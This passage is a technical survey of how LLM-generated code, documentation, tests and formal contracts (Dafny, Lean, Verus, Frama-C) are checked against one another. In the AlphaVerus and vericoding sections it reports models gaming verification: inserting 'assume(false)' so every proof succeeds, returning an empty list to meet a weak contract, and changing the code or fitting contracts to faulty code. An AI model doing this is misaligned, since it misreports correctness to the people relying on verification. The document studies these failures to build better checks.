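*Can LLMs Compress (and Decompress)?* (Maveli, Vergari and Cohen, 2026) tested a stricter loop without English. A model had to predict the output of a compression algorithm without running it, then recover the original data exactly. The 15 models, with 1 to 33 billion parameters, often passed the separate tasks but failed the full round trip. They failed even with run-length encoding, which replaces a run of identical characters with the character and a count. Passing a check in each direction is therefore weaker evidence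 of coherent understanding than it might seem.

### Comments that contradict their code

Programmers looked for mismatches between comments and code long before language models could write comments or code. iComment, published in 2007, searched C and C++ programs for comments containing words such as "must" and "should". It extracted rules about locks and function calls, then analysed the code for violations without running it. Its successor, tComment, extracted rules about null values from Java documentation and tested them by running the code. *DocPrism* (Xu, Wahab and colleagues, 2025) states that 61% of iComment's reports and 48% of tComment's were correct. RustC4, a newer tool, uses a language model to extract number ranges and similar limits from Rust documentation, and more than 95% of its reports are correct.

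These tools in effect turn a sentence of documentation into a small contract. They can be precise because they handle only a few kinds of sentence and ignore the rest.

Simply asking a language model to find inconsistencies between documentation and code works badly. Llama 3.1 70B flagged over 90% of functions in real projects, and GPT-4.1 flagged 82–91%. The models reported details missing from the documentation, which is normally shorter than the code it describes. Xu and colleagues don't consider most of these omissions errors. Their tool, DocPrism, makes the model fill in a form with separate questions about documented features that the code lacks, statements that the code contradicts, and code that the documentation doesn't mention. DocPrism then discards the answers about undocumented code. A model that was instead instructed not to report undocumented code still flagged 98% of a set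 of 52 Python functions, compared with 14% for DocPrism.

The main experiment used 1,991 functions from 20 popular open-source projects in Python, TypeScript, C++ and Java. Nobody had planted any errors. DocPrism flagged 337 functions, and Xu and colleagues checked each one by hand:

```
              functions    real errors    false alarms    precision
Python           500            61              32            66%
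TypeScript       494            57              24            70%
C++              497            40              31            56%
Java             500            53              39            58%
total          1,991           211             126            63%
```

In one of the real errors, the documentation of a TypeScript function gave the return value as the highest index plus one, but the code returned the index without adding one. DocPrism can't determine which of the two is wrong, so it shows both passages to a developer. About half of the false alarms came from faulty reasoning about the code or the documentation. Another third arose because the model lacked information about the behavior of a function that the code called.

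The results imply that at least 11% of these functions had a real mismatch with their documentation, even though they came from well-maintained projects. They also imply that rejecting everything DocPrism flagged would turn away about 7% of the functions with no confirmed error. Nobody inspected the functions DocPrism didn't flag, so the number of errors it missed is unknown. Xu and colleagues did label all of the functions in the set of 52 Python functions. They report a recall of 71% for that set, but the other figures in the same table are consistent with DocPrism finding five of six errors, or 83%. Six errors are too few to estimate recall reliably.

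The comparison with an older tool, C4RLLaMA, suggests that accuracy on artificial test data can overstate accuracy on real code. C4RLLaMA's developers had trained and tested it on pairs that combined a function's old comment with a later version of its code. On such pairs, 83% of its reports were correct, but it flagged all of the 500 real Java functions, and only 8% of a sample of those reports were correct. CloverBench's errors are also artificial, though people designed them individually.

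More recent work extends the search beyond individual functions. *READU* (2026) checks a project's README file for errors whenever the code changes. Its evaluation covers 6,000 changes in six projects.

### Running what the documentation promises

Some contradictions are hard to find by reading. The Java method `startsWithAny` reports whether a text begins with any of several strings. Its documentation described the comparison as case-insensitive, so "HELLO World!" should have matched "hell", but the comparison, which happens several function calls deeper, was case-sensitive. GPT-4.1 mini usually answered no when Kiecker, Sparka and colleagues (2026), in *CASCADE*, asked it whether the method contained an inconsistency.

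Their tool, CASCADE, has a model write tests from the documentation and runs them on the existing code. If a test fails, either the code or the test may be wrong. The model therefore writes a new implementation from the same documentation, and CASCADE runs the tests again:

```
existing code    new code    conclusion
fails            passes      evidence of an inconsistency
fails            fails       the test is probably wrong, so ignore it
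passes           passes      no evidence of an inconsistency
passes           fails       the new code is probably wrong, so report nothing
```

Kiecker and colleagues collected 71 documentation errors that developers had later corrected, along with the corrected versions. Running the tests on the existing code alone found 41 of the errors but produced 27 false alarms. The full procedure found 15 errors and produced two false alarms, for a precision of 88% and a recall of 21%. When they added more correct functions, so that nine in ten were consistent, precision fell to 39% because there were many more chances of a false alarm.

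Kiecker and colleagues also used CASCADE, with an older model, to look for unknown errors in 34 projects. They give figures for nine of these, which contain 7,756 functions. CASCADE flagged 74 functions, and 30 of the reports were correct, a precision of about 41%. They considered 13 of those 30 important enough to report, and the developers have fixed 10. Precision may have been lower across all 34 projects, since each of the nine had at least one error worth reporting.

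Both false alarms in the smaller experiment arose because the documentation left something unspecified and the model made the same wrong assumption in the test and in the new code. Because these two agreed, they looked like evidence against code that was correct.

### Tests and assertions in place of the contract

CASCADE uses tests as a third artifact alongside the documentation and the code. *Enhancing Large Language Models in Coding Through Multi-Perspective Self-Consistency* (Huang, Lu and colleagues, 2023) uses both tests and specifications, and generates many of each. The specifications are preconditions and postconditions written as ordinary Python functions, so Python can evaluate them on a particular input and output, but the method doesn't prove that they hold for all inputs.

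For each task, GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote 200 solutions, 50 specifications and 100 tests. The method measures agreement between every two outputs of different kinds. For a solution g, a specification with conditions pre and post, and a test with input x and expected output y, the measures are:

```
solution and specification    share of inputs x for which  pre(x) implies post(x, g(x))
solution and test             1 if g(x) = y, otherwise 0
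specification and test        1 if pre(x) and post(x, y) both hold, otherwise 0
```

It then gives every output i a score f(i), chosen to minimise this sum:

```
α · Σ w(i,j) · (f(i) − f(j))²   +   (1 − α) · ½ · Σ (f(i) − φ(i))²
```

Here w(i,j) is the agreement between two outputs, and α sets the balance between the two terms. The first term pulls the scores of agreeing outputs together. The second keeps each score close to a starting value φ(i). In one successful version, a solution has a high starting value if it behaves the same way as many other solutions and satisfies many tests and specifications. The method then selects the solution with the highest final score.

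The numbers are now history, since they come from a model released in 2022–23, but they show what each kind of artifact contributed:

```
share of tasks solved              HumanEval      MBPP     CodeContests
one attempt by GPT-3.5 Turbo         68.4%        66.8%         2.6%
selection with both artifacts        83.4%        73.2%        10.1%
    without specifications           82.3%        70.2%         9.2%
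    without tests                    78.3%        72.0%         8.7%
```

Using either the tests or the specifications alone gave most of the improvement, which is surprising because many of them were incorrect. On HumanEval, only 64% of the tests and 46% of the specifications were correct, compared with 68% of the solutions. On MBPP, 54% of the specifications and 35% of the tests were correct. The method can tolerate such errors if they are scattered.

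The method also assumes that two outputs that agree are either both right or both wrong. A weak specification breaks this assumption because it agrees with correct and incorrect programs alike. The method always selects a program, and on about one HumanEval task in six that program was wrong. A high score does not mean that the program has been accepted in Clover's sense.

*RLAnything* (2026) still uses the method, with eight solutions, eight tests and eight specifications per task. Simpler selection rules that use only code and tests are also common. *A Theoretical Analysis of Test-Driven Code Generation* (2026) interprets several of them as different estimates of the probability that a program is correct. When several programs pass the same tests, these rules can produce ties, which *SPARK* (2026) breaks with measures of code quality such as complexity. These measures may favour code that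 is easier to maintain, but they provide no direct evidence that the code meets the request.

A newer method addresses the fact that bad tests count as much as good ones. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ACES*, set aside one test at a time and rank the programs by their results on the others. If the programs that pass the missing test also tend to rank higher, the test gets more weight. In expectation, the measure of agreement satisfies:

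```
agreement − 1/2  =  c · δ

agreement   chance that a program passing the test ranks above one failing it
δ           pass rate among correct programs − pass rate among incorrect programs
```

The factor c is positive if the other tests rank correct programs above incorrect ones more than half the time. The method can then identify useful tests without knowing which programs are correct. If most tests share the programs' mistake, c can be negative, in which case the method favours the misleading tests.

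On solutions and tests from the earlier study, ACES solved 84.2% of HumanEval and 72.4% of MBPP without using specifications, almost the same as Huang and colleagues achieved with them. ACES used about 500 tests per task and they used 100, so better weighting may not fully explain its results. Still, on these tasks, a large set of tests seems to have nearly made up for the lack of generated specifications.

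### What a test, an assertion and a proof each add

A test, an executable assertion and a proved contract differ in how many inputs they cover and how tightly they constrain the output:

```
                        inputs covered              constraint on the output
test                    one                         usually one exact value
executable assertion    every input someone runs    whatever the condition requires
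proved contract         every permitted input       whatever the condition requires
```

A test for maxArray might require the answer 9 for `[3, 9, 4]`. This test exposes the method that looks only at the first and last elements, but a program that fails only on arrays of exactly 1,000 elements would pass. An assertion containing both postconditions doesn't need an expected answer, so a computer can check it on millions of random arrays. It will catch the 1,000-element fault only if one of those arrays has that length and triggers the error. The proof covers that case even if nobody thought of it.

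A test can reveal more than a proof if the condition is weak. Dafny can prove that the first-or-last method returns an element of the array, but the single test for `[3, 9, 4]` shows that it returns the wrong one. *Self-Spec Verifiable Code Generation* (2026) therefore scores whether the verifier accepts the code separately from what share of a list of human-written requirements follows logically from the generated specification.

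In the Clover paper, Sun and colleagues considered adding unit tests but judged that they give weaker assurance than contracts. They also argued that tests can be harder to generate, because the model has to work out a computation's result instead of stating a property of it. The accuracy figures from Huang and colleagues support this for MBPP but not for HumanEval. Correct tests may also miss faults. *TestSuiteBench* (2026) had coding agents write tests from specifications and repeatedly corrected the specifications where they were vague or contradictory. More of the tests became valid, but they still caught only a small share of the faults deliberately introduced into the programs.

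Dai and colleagues look for a stricter form of agreement that needs no contract. They regard generated postconditions as weak evidence because many wrong programs can satisfy the same one. For the contest problem mentioned earlier, which GPT-4o usually failed, 73% of the model's postconditions were equivalent to one that accepted both the correct program and a common wrong one. Their method has the model also solve a related problem that calls for a different algorithm, such as recovering the input from the output. The two problems must correspond so closely that each wrong solution to the first matches only one wrong behaviour in the second, which makes an accidental match unlikely. On two collections of contest problems, this raised the probability of selecting a correct program by 16% over methods that included generated tests and specifications. However, the model has to solve at least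 two problems, and many functions are hard to invert because several inputs lead to the same output.

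## Can a proof succeed because the contract is weak or was written to fit the code?

A verifier can accept a wrong program because the contract is weak and permits the program's wrong answers along with the right ones. It can also accept one because a model wrote the contract by taking the required behaviour from the faulty code instead of from the description.

The faulty version of maxArray that returns the larger of the first and last elements meets both of these contracts:

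```
weak      ensures exists j :: 0 <= j < a.Length && a[j] == m

misled    ensures m == a[0] || m == a[a.Length - 1]
          ensures m >= a[0] && m >= a[a.Length - 1]
```

For the array `[3, 9, 4]`, the weak contract accepts 3, 9 or 4, while the misled contract accepts only 4. A correct maximum search returns 9, which satisfies the weak contract but violates the misled one.

The misled contract is also precise, since it allows exactly one output for every array. The uniqueness proof that Silva and colleagues use to recognize strong contracts would therefore succeed on it. A method for finding weak contracts can thus fail to flag a misled one.

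### Proofs with little to prove

Some verified programs have no postcondition. Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026), in *Verified but Vacuous*, rebuilt a published system that has a language model write Dafny code and then compiles it to Python. When Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 wrote the programs for HumanEval, Dafny accepted 99.1% of them, but 94.7% of the accepted programs had no postcondition. Dafny had proved that these programs terminate and never read outside an array, but not that they compute anything in particular. The system's prompt puts the expected results into statements that Dafny assumes during the proof and checks only when the program runs. Vempaty and colleagues therefore criticize the verification rate as a measure and don't fault the system.

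Requiring a postcondition only partly solves the problem. One system that generates verified Rust programs requires every method to have a postcondition that refers to a condition defined in a separate specification. Even so, 11.5% of its verified programs failed hidden tests on one benchmark and 14.8% on another. A failed test doesn't prove that the contract was at fault, but when the program has been verified, a weak or mistaken contract is the first thing to suspect.

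Experts write weak contracts too. Silva and colleagues give the example of IronFleet, a distributed system written and verified in Dafny. Its code carried out each request exactly once, but its contract did not require this. Other researchers disabled the code that filters out repeated requests, and the system still verified.

In *A benchmark for vericoding*, Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) checked by hand for contracts that were too weak or poorly translated. "Vericoding" is their word for generating verified code from a formal contract. Their benchmark has 12,504 contracts in Dafny, Verus and Lean, many of them translated by a language model from another language. They picked five random successes for each language and source, about 120 programs in total. Roughly 9% of the contracts were too weak, and another 15% were poor translations of the originals. These shares may overstate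 the problem in the benchmark as a whole, because a model is more likely to succeed when the contract is easy to satisfy.

One Lean contract in the benchmark was meant for a function that sorts a list and removes duplicates. It required the result to be sorted and to meet this condition for every x:

```
x is in the result   <==>   x is in the input  and  x occurs exactly once in the result
```

A model returned the empty list. No x is in an empty list or occurs in it exactly once, so both sides of the condition are false for every x and the condition holds. The sorting example at the start used the same empty-list program, but here a model found it without being asked to. A test in a comment in the same file expects a list of six numbers, and running it would have exposed the error.

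### Regenerating the code

Clover's contract-to-code check missed most of the weakened contracts in CloverBench because GPT-4 tended to write the intended program anyway. A more dependable check deliberately searches for a different program that also satisfies the contract.

Silva and colleagues' tool makes small changes to the original code and keeps each changed version that Dafny still verifies against the same contract. It then runs the original and each remaining version on the same generated inputs. If their outputs differ, the contract allows more than one output for the same input.

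One example program calculates how many rungs to add to a ladder so that no step exceeds a given distance. Its only postcondition is that the result is not negative. A tool replaced the whole body with `result := 0`, and Dafny verified it. For a ladder whose only rung is at height 463 and a maximum step of 1, the original returns 462 and the replacement returns 0. The benchmark that supplied this contract had labelled it strong. Among the single-method files with that label, 70.2% allowed more than one output for the same input.

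The search found a second program for 3,055 of the 3,323 contracts in the collection that allow more than one output (91.9%). It can miss a weak contract when every program that reveals the weakness is very different from the original. It also can't determine whether the author is happy for the outputs to vary. For example, a contract for a function that may return the position of any match should allow several outputs.

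### Looking for a trivial program

*AlphaVerus* (Aggarwal, Parno and Welleck, 2024) needed a filter for weak contracts because the system learns from its own output. The open model Llama 3.1 70B translates Dafny programs into Verus, and the translations that verify become examples for later rounds. A bad translation that verifies can therefore lead to more bad translations.

In a trial with 100 programs and the filters off, the model began inserting `assume(false)`, a debugging statement that makes any proof succeed, first in one program and soon in all of them. A simple text search can block this statement. To catch weak contracts, the system gives a model only the contract and has it try up to 32 times to satisfy it with a trivial program, typically one to five lines that return a constant or an empty array. If Verus verifies any of these programs, the system discards the translation.

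This filter would catch the ladder contract and the empty list, but not a weak contract that still takes some work to satisfy. Suppose the contract for maxArray required only that no element exceed m. Dafny's integers have no upper limit, so no constant works for every array, and even the shortest program that meets the contract has to go through the array. But a program that does this could still return the maximum plus one. The filter can also reject good contracts, since some tasks have a one-line solution.

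Aggarwal and colleagues use a third filter as well, in which a model compares the translated contract with the original. An example that they print as a successful translation shows what can get past everything. The Dafny function starts at 0 and, for each number up to n, subtracts the number if the running total is larger than it and adds it otherwise. The translated contract instead requires n(n + 1)/2:

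```
n                        0    1    2    3    4
original function        0    1    3    6    2
translated contract      0    1    3    6   10
```

The translated code also computes n(n + 1)/2, so the proof succeeds. The contract specifies a single answer for every n, so it is not weak, but both the contract and the code are wrong from n = 4 onwards.

### Trying wrong outputs

*Spec-Harness* (Misu, Lopes and colleagues, 2026) tests a contract directly against correct and wrong outputs. The tool works on Java methods with contracts in JML, a notation similar to Dafny's. For each method, it takes five inputs with their correct outputs and changes each output into up to five wrong ones, for instance by adding or subtracting 1 or 2. For each pair, it replaces the method's body with the fixed input and output, and the verifier tries to prove that the contract accepts or rejects the pair. Pairs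 that the verifier can't decide don't count.

The tool scores preconditions and postconditions separately, because they can fail in opposite directions. One method in their test set swaps upper and lower case and returns any other character unchanged. A language model wrote this contract for it:

```
requires  c >= 'A' && c <= 'z'
ensures   (c >= 'a' && c <= 'z')  ==>  (\result >= 'A' && \result <= 'Z')
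```

The verifier accepted the contract even though its postcondition is too weak and its precondition is too strong. The postcondition allows Q as the capital of b and doesn't cover capital letters as input. The precondition excludes characters such as + that the method handles correctly.

Misu and colleagues collected 14,936 verified contracts from 136 runs of older tools and language models. Of these, 22.7% had no postcondition, and in another 5.6% or so the model had changed the code it was supposed to describe. Only 35.6% both accepted at least three quarters of the correct outputs and rejected at least three quarters of the wrong ones.

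Houdini, a tool that predates language models, starts with a large set of candidate conditions and deletes those that the verifier refutes. It had the highest verification rate, 94% on one of the two benchmarks, but only 2% of its contracts there met the standard just described. The verifier never refutes a precondition, so Houdini keeps contradictory ones. In about nine out of ten of its verified contracts with a postcondition, the precondition ruled out every valid input, which left nothing to prove. A missing precondition can instead prevent a proof. Agarwal and colleagues describe a contest problem in which all but one of the given rectangles are guaranteed to share a point. Two models left this guarantee out of their contracts, which made it impossible to prove a correct solution.

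Scores of this kind help a model while it is still writing. When OpenAI's coding agent Codex had access to them, the share of tasks with an adequate, verified contract rose from 60% to 75% on one benchmark and from 25% to 41% on a sample of the other, measured on tests the agent had not seen. Claude Code improved less, and more of its contracts failed to verify because stronger postconditions are harder to prove.

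The tool can miss errors on untested inputs and wrong outputs unlike the ones it tries. Its verdict agreed with that of two human raters on only 67 of 100 contracts. A more basic limitation is that it gets the right outputs by running a reference implementation and treating its results as correct. If that code is the faulty maxArray, the "right" output for `[3, 9, 4]` is 4. A contract that matches the faulty code then gets a perfect score, and one that describes the intended behavior looks defective.

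### 903 wrong programs

None of these countermeasures is designed for misled contracts, which have to be compared with something other than the code. In *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, Wang, Chen and colleagues measured how often models write misled contracts. Most earlier studies had models write contracts for correct code and counted a proof as a success. In this study, most of the programs were wrong, and the models were not told this.

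The programs come from a collection of human solutions to programming-contest problems. Wang and colleagues kept solutions that could run as C and had either passed or given a wrong answer, leaving out those that crashed or ran too slowly. They rewrote each one as a function with arguments and a return value, then reran the contest's tests to check that its behaviour had not changed. The final set has 1,403 programs for 500 problems, with 500 correct programs and 903 wrong ones.

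GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek-v4-pro each received the problem description and a program, and wrote a contract with any loop invariants and assertions. Frama-C, a verifier for C, then attempted the proof with a 30-second limit. If the contract is faithful, the proof should fail for a wrong program.

A failed proof may also have other causes, so the researchers ran each wrong program on up to 40 contest tests while a second tool watched for violations of the contract. They combined the two results as follows:

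```
label       proof       when the program runs on the tests
correct     fails       contract rejects more than 40% of the wrong answers
wrong       fails       contract rejects 40% of the wrong answers or fewer
weak        succeeds    contract rejects 40% of the wrong answers or fewer,
                        and at most 10% of the right ones
misled      succeeds    any other pattern
```

Contracts went unclassified if too few tests could run or too many timed out. These are the results for the 903 wrong programs:

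```
                                    GPT-5.4-mini    GPT-5.5    DeepSeek-v4-pro
contracts the parser accepted            490           727           513
    correct                              222           235           219
    wrong                                103           156           109
    misled                                48            27            36
    weak                                  35             6            33
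    unclassified                          82           303           116
wrong programs that verified              83            33            69
```

Of the contracts that the parser accepted, 4.5% of those written by GPT-5.5 let the wrong program verify, compared with 13.5% for DeepSeek-v4-pro and 16.9% for GPT-5.4-mini. More than half of these contracts were misled for each model, including 27 of 33 for GPT-5.5. Only about a quarter of the wrong programs received a contract labelled correct, whichever model wrote it.

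The better model wrote far fewer contracts that let errors through, and those contracts were rarely just too loose. This fits the idea that a capable model can describe precisely what code does, including its mistakes.

### How far to trust the labels

The rule for misled contracts is odd as described. If a program provably meets its contract, it can't violate the postcondition on a permitted input. A contract that exactly reproduces the program's mistake should therefore accept every run and be labeled "weak". Violations would come mostly from preconditions that exclude the test's input.

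The human labels are better evidence. Reviewers classified 50 contracts for each of the three models, and the counts imply that 25 of each 50 had let the wrong program verify. The reviewers called 48 of those 75 contracts misled and 27 weak, and misled contracts were the majority for every model. These labels support the main finding, even if the automatic rule is a questionable way to reach it.

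The share of faithful contracts is less certain. A contract can be labeled "correct" without accepting right answers, so some contracts with that label may be far too strict. The share could also be too low, because many contracts went unclassified, including 42% of those by GPT-5.5, which often defined helper functions and axioms that the testing tool could not handle. The proof failed for every unclassified contract, and some of these contracts were probably faithful. The human sample included 25 contracts by GPT-5.5 whose proofs had failed. Reviewers judged 15 of them correct, while the automatic rule labeled only seven correct. If those 25 are typical, GPT-5.5 wrote a faithful contract for nearly half of the wrong programs rather than a quarter. For the other two models, the same calculation gives about a quarter.

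The acceptance rates are also low in large part because the prover is weak. Programs without loops make up 21% of the wrong programs but 69% of the 185 wrong acceptances. Proofs nearly always fail for programs with nested loops, even correct ones, for which only six of 516 attempts succeeded. A longer time limit or a better prover would accept more correct programs, but it would also let through more contracts written to fit wrong code. The researchers also switched off the models' reasoning modes, so current models might do considerably better with reasoning on.

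### What repeated repair did

One remedy is to have the model derive the requirements before it sees the code, which Wang and colleagues tried in a workflow called RULER. The model first derives the expected preconditions and postconditions from the description alone, then also receives the code and writes the full contract. It revises the contract using Frama-C's messages in up to three rounds of repair, while a judge decides whether to continue. The judge can stop the repair after a failed proof if it rates the contract as faithful and the program as wrong.

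```

one prompt    two stages    two stages

and repair
correct programs that verified                 18.5%         16.5%         24.3%
wrong programs with a "correct" contract       25.0%         25.1%         29.5%
```

Splitting the task into two stages barely helped. Repair helped, but mostly by getting more contracts past the parser. Among the contracts that the parser accepted for wrong programs, the share labelled correct fell for all three models, for example from 42.7% to 37.6% for DeepSeek-v4-pro. The numbers of wrong, misled and weak contracts did not fall consistently from round to round. GPT-5.5 did best after one round of repair and then got worse.

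Frama-C's messages describe a conflict between contract and code without indicating which is at fault. Changing the contract is sensible if the code is right, but if the code is wrong, it brings the contract closer to the mistake. The judge evidently could not reliably tell these cases apart.

### Reasoning in prose instead

The study also compared contracts with HoarePrompt, a method that Bouras, Dai and colleagues introduced in 2025. It is structured like a formal proof but doesn't use a prover. A language model follows the program's control flow, describes in ordinary language what is true at each point, and then uses these descriptions to judge whether the program meets the requirement.

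The published comparison is hard on the contracts. It counts a wrong program as an error unless its contract has the label "correct", even if the proof failed and the program was in fact rejected. A fairer comparison counts only the wrong programs that verified. The last column below assumes that half of all submitted programs are correct:

```
                        correct programs    wrong programs    accepted programs
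                        accepted            accepted          that are correct
contract and proof
    GPT-5.4-mini             14.6%               9.2%               61%
    DeepSeek-v4-pro          15.6%               7.6%               67%
    GPT-5.5                  25.2%               3.7%               87%
HoarePrompt
    GPT-5.4-mini             60.5%              20.2%               75%
    DeepSeek-v4-pro          78.5%              24.9%               76%
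    GPT-5.5                  87.5%               6.4%               93%
```

Checking programs against the contracts accepted fewer wrong programs, but it also rejected most of the correct ones. A program accepted by HoarePrompt was more likely to be correct than one accepted by the contract check, even though HoarePrompt produces no proof. With GPT-5.4-mini, about two in five programs with a machine-checked proof would be wrong.

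HoarePrompt ran on only 557 of the programs, so the two halves of the table are not strictly comparable. It also used several times as many tokens as a single request for a contract. Switching off the reasoning mode may have hurt its results less, because it makes the model write out its reasoning anyway. A variant that works through loops one iteration at a time used even more tokens and did worse.

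### What the writer of the contract should see

Before turning to wrong programs, Wang and colleagues had the models write contracts for the 500 correct ones, with different amounts of information:

```
the model read                              proofs that succeeded, of 1,500
the code only                                          341
the description and the code                           277
the description and the signature                      139
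```

The proof was most likely to succeed when the model had never seen the problem description. One problem defines a figure made of grid cells step by step and asks how many cells the n-th figure has. The program correctly returns 2n(n − 1) + 1. When GPT-5.5 had read the description, it also defined the number step by step in the contract, and Frama-C could not prove that the formula gives the same result. When it had only the code, it copied the formula into the postcondition, so the proof succeeded at once and would have succeeded just as easily if the formula had been wrong.

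A system that selects contracts by whether the proof succeeds favours contracts that follow the code, which defeats the purpose when the code's correctness is in doubt. A model should write the contract first, from the description and the signature, without access to the code or the verifier's error messages about it. This is for the same reason that a back-translator should not have access to the docstring. Clover's docstring-to-contract check already works this way. The models in the study by Faria and colleagues, however, had access to the code, and a few of their contracts followed it instead of the description.

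The poor result in the last row of the table isn't good evidence against this order, because a proof can fail even when the contract is good. A model that hasn't seen the code can't write its loop invariants, and without them a proof about a loop usually fails. With only the description and the signature, five of 663 proofs succeeded for programs with simple loops and none for programs with nested ones.

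The solution is to split the work differently from RULER, whose second stage may rewrite everything. One model writes the preconditions and postconditions from the description, and the system then locks them. A second model sees the code and may add only invariants and assertions. If the proof fails, the second model can change its additions or the code, but a change to the contract needs a reason from the description. The C study did not test this arrangement. Bursuc and colleagues used locked contracts, with a model writing both code and proof, and at least one of their nine models succeeded on 82% of the Dafny tasks, 44% of those in Verus and 27% of those in Lean. Locking the contract is thus workable in Dafny, but most tasks in Verus and Lean still failed. Locking also makes any weakness in the contract permanent, so the search for a second or trivial program that satisfies the contract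 has to come first.

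## Which mistakes survive when all three artifacts agree?

Each of the 240 faulty programs in CloverBench has at least one correct artifact, so there is always something for the faulty ones to conflict with. Sun and colleagues left out programs in which the docstring, contract and code all change, which they describe as either nonsense or variants of another correct program. For example, if someone replaces "maximum" with "minimum" throughout maxArray, the result correctly finds the minimum, and a consistency checker should accept it. If the three changes don't match one another, Sun and colleagues expect the program to be easier to reject than the ones they tested.

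This makes sense for a benchmark of consistency. But if the user asked for the maximum, accepting a program that returns the minimum is a false acceptance, and the three artifacts are the same whichever one the user wanted. Sun and colleagues concede that the checks cannot detect an edge case that all three artifacts miss, though they had not come across one. Their experiments were unlikely to reveal one, because the docstrings existed before the checks ran and served as the standard of correctness. A program that faithfully followed a mistaken docstring would have counted as correct.

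*AuXSpec* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) gives a rough idea of how often a shared error goes undetected in a related setting. In its system, models write Lean contracts for problems from LeetCode, a site for practising programming interviews. Each postcondition has one form that states what a correct answer is and another that a computer can run on test cases, and a proof shows that the two agree on every valid input. The contracts must also pass a fixed set of tests and several model judges.

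One of the researchers reviewed 300 of these problems by hand. The review and the proofs together exposed errors in 14 contracts. For nine of these, or 3% of the problems reviewed, the proof had already succeeded with the same wrong meaning in both forms of the contract. A single reviewer may have missed others. The system derives the runnable form from the other, so any misunderstanding in the original tends to carry over.

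### Where a shared mistake comes from

Some joint mistakes begin with a wrong or incomplete description. Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026), in *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, audited CLEVER, a benchmark of 161 small programming tasks in Lean. One task asks for a root of a polynomial of odd degree. The answer has to be a fraction, but some of these polynomials, such as x³ + 2, have no such root, and the description doesn't mention approximation. All the contracts that models wrote from the description required an exact root, whereas the benchmark's own contract allowed a small error. The gap came to light because no program can meet the exact contract for every input. The weather station's missing convention is harder to notice because a program can easily meet the resulting contract.

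A description can also be ambiguous, and a model may resolve the ambiguity the same wrong way each time. Another CLEVER task requires dates in the form mm-dd-yyyy but leaves open whether a single-digit month or day is acceptable. If the user wants to allow 3-5-2024 but the model reads the format strictly every time, the contract, the code and the regenerated versions will all reject that date. For 13 of the 161 tasks, none of Claude Opus 4.6's contracts matched the benchmark's, although both readings were defensible.

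When an edge case is missing, the right answer is usually clear once someone thinks of the input. One task asks whether the keys of a dictionary are all in lower case or all in upper case. The benchmark's contract converts the case of each key and checks whether the key changes. A key made of digits never changes, so it passes both the lower-case and upper-case tests. GPT-5.4 wrote a contract with the same flaw from the description, and Lean accepted a proof that the two contracts were equivalent.

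Other requirements, such as speed, security and the absence of side effects, may not appear in any of the three artifacts. Of the implementations that passed every test in the AuXSpec study, a model judge rejected 19.6% because they might never finish or would take too long on the largest permitted inputs. Dafny's proof covers termination but not speed. A password checker could meet its contract and still print the password on the screen, since a postcondition about the returned value doesn't forbid printing. Clover's code-to-docstring check might reveal this, but it prompts the model to leave out implementation details.

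The artifacts may also rest on a false assumption about the software around them. kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes a test of a verified version of zlib, a widely used compression library. The tester ran it 105 million times on automatically generated inputs and found no memory errors in the verified code, but did find two bugs outside the part that the proofs covered. One was a buffer overflow (writing past the end of allotted memory) in the runtime that supports compiled Lean programs.

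The verifier can be at fault too. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) showed that stable versions of Lean up to 4.33.1 could mark a bogus proof as checked. The developers have since corrected the error. A more ordinary risk is that verification engineers sometimes replace the methods a program calls with simplified stand-ins, which can be inaccurate. *Verifying Verified Code* (2021) found a case in previously verified code where an inaccurate stand-in had hidden an error in the specification.

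### Two appointments at nine o'clock

The following example is constructed for illustration. A clinic stores the day's appointments as a list of start times, in minutes after midnight. It asks a language model for a program that reports whether any two entries are closer together than a threshold t. The model writes all three artifacts:

```
docstring    Reports whether a contains two different values less than t apart.

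contract     b  <==>  for some positions i and j,
                      a[i] < a[j]  and  a[j] - a[i] < t

code         set b to false
             for each position i
                 for each position j
                     if a[i] < a[j] and a[j] - a[i] < t, set b to true
```

The condition `a[i] < a[j]` stops the code from comparing each entry with itself, which would give a distance of zero and return true for every non-empty list. But the model required different values when it should have required different positions. With a threshold of ten minutes and the list `[540, 540, 600]`, the program returns false even though the clinic has two patients booked for nine o'clock.

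All six Clover checks can pass:

```
check                    result                                 comparison
code meets contract      -                                      Dafny can prove it
contract to code         code that tests a[i] < a[j]            outputs agree
docstring to contract    a[i] != a[j], less than t apart        Dafny can prove equivalence
contract to docstring    "one entry is smaller than another,    judge answers yes
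                         by less than t"
docstring to code        code that skips equal values           outputs agree
code to docstring        "two unequal entries are less than     judge answers yes
                         t apart"
```

Proving that the code meets the contract is straightforward, because the code sets b to true exactly when it finds a pair that the contract describes. The two contracts are also equivalent. If two values differ, one is smaller, and its position can serve as i. Conversely, if one value is smaller than another, the two differ. Dafny may need help proving this equivalence. The original and regenerated code return the same output for every list, so even a perfect comparison would find no difference.

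The previous section's checks for weak contracts wouldn't help either, because the contract allows exactly one answer for each list and threshold, and a function that always returned the same answer would violate it.

Clover could still catch the error by accident. If the task is familiar, the model might write code that counts equal entries as close, despite the wording. The new code's output would differ from the original's only on a list where the only close entries are equal, so at least one of the five test inputs would have to be such a list.

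If the docstring were the clinic's own sentence, with the words "any two entries", a model would probably write a contract that requires different positions. The equivalence proof would then fail, because only the new contract requires the answer to be true for `[540, 540]`. The model in the example lost the requirement when it rephrased the request, before any check ran.

CLEVER contains a real error very close to this one. The task is to find the two closest numbers in a list, but the benchmark's contract compares only distinct values, so it misses pairs of equal numbers, whose gap is zero. The model Kimi K2.5 made the same omission when it wrote a contract from the description, and Lean accepted a proof that the two contracts were equivalent. Neither Kimi nor GPT-5.4 identified the benchmark's contract as faulty in any run, but Claude did, and the benchmark's authors accepted the finding.

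Sosso and colleagues found 80 faulty contracts in CLEVER, and only three model-generated contracts repeated one of these faults and passed the equivalence test. This is only partly encouraging, because 48 of the 80 contain slips in the use of Lean, such as missing brackets, which a model working from the description is not particularly likely to repeat. All three repeated errors concerned the meaning of the task. People wrote the original contracts, so the figures don't show how often a model would repeat its own mistakes.

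Two other proofs succeeded because both contracts were impossible to meet. This can happen because CLEVER compares contracts through the programs that satisfy them, whereas Clover compares them case by case:

```
CLEVER    for every program f:
              f meets P on all inputs  <==>  f meets Q on all inputs

Clover    for every permitted input and every result:
              P accepts the result  <==>  Q accepts the result
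```

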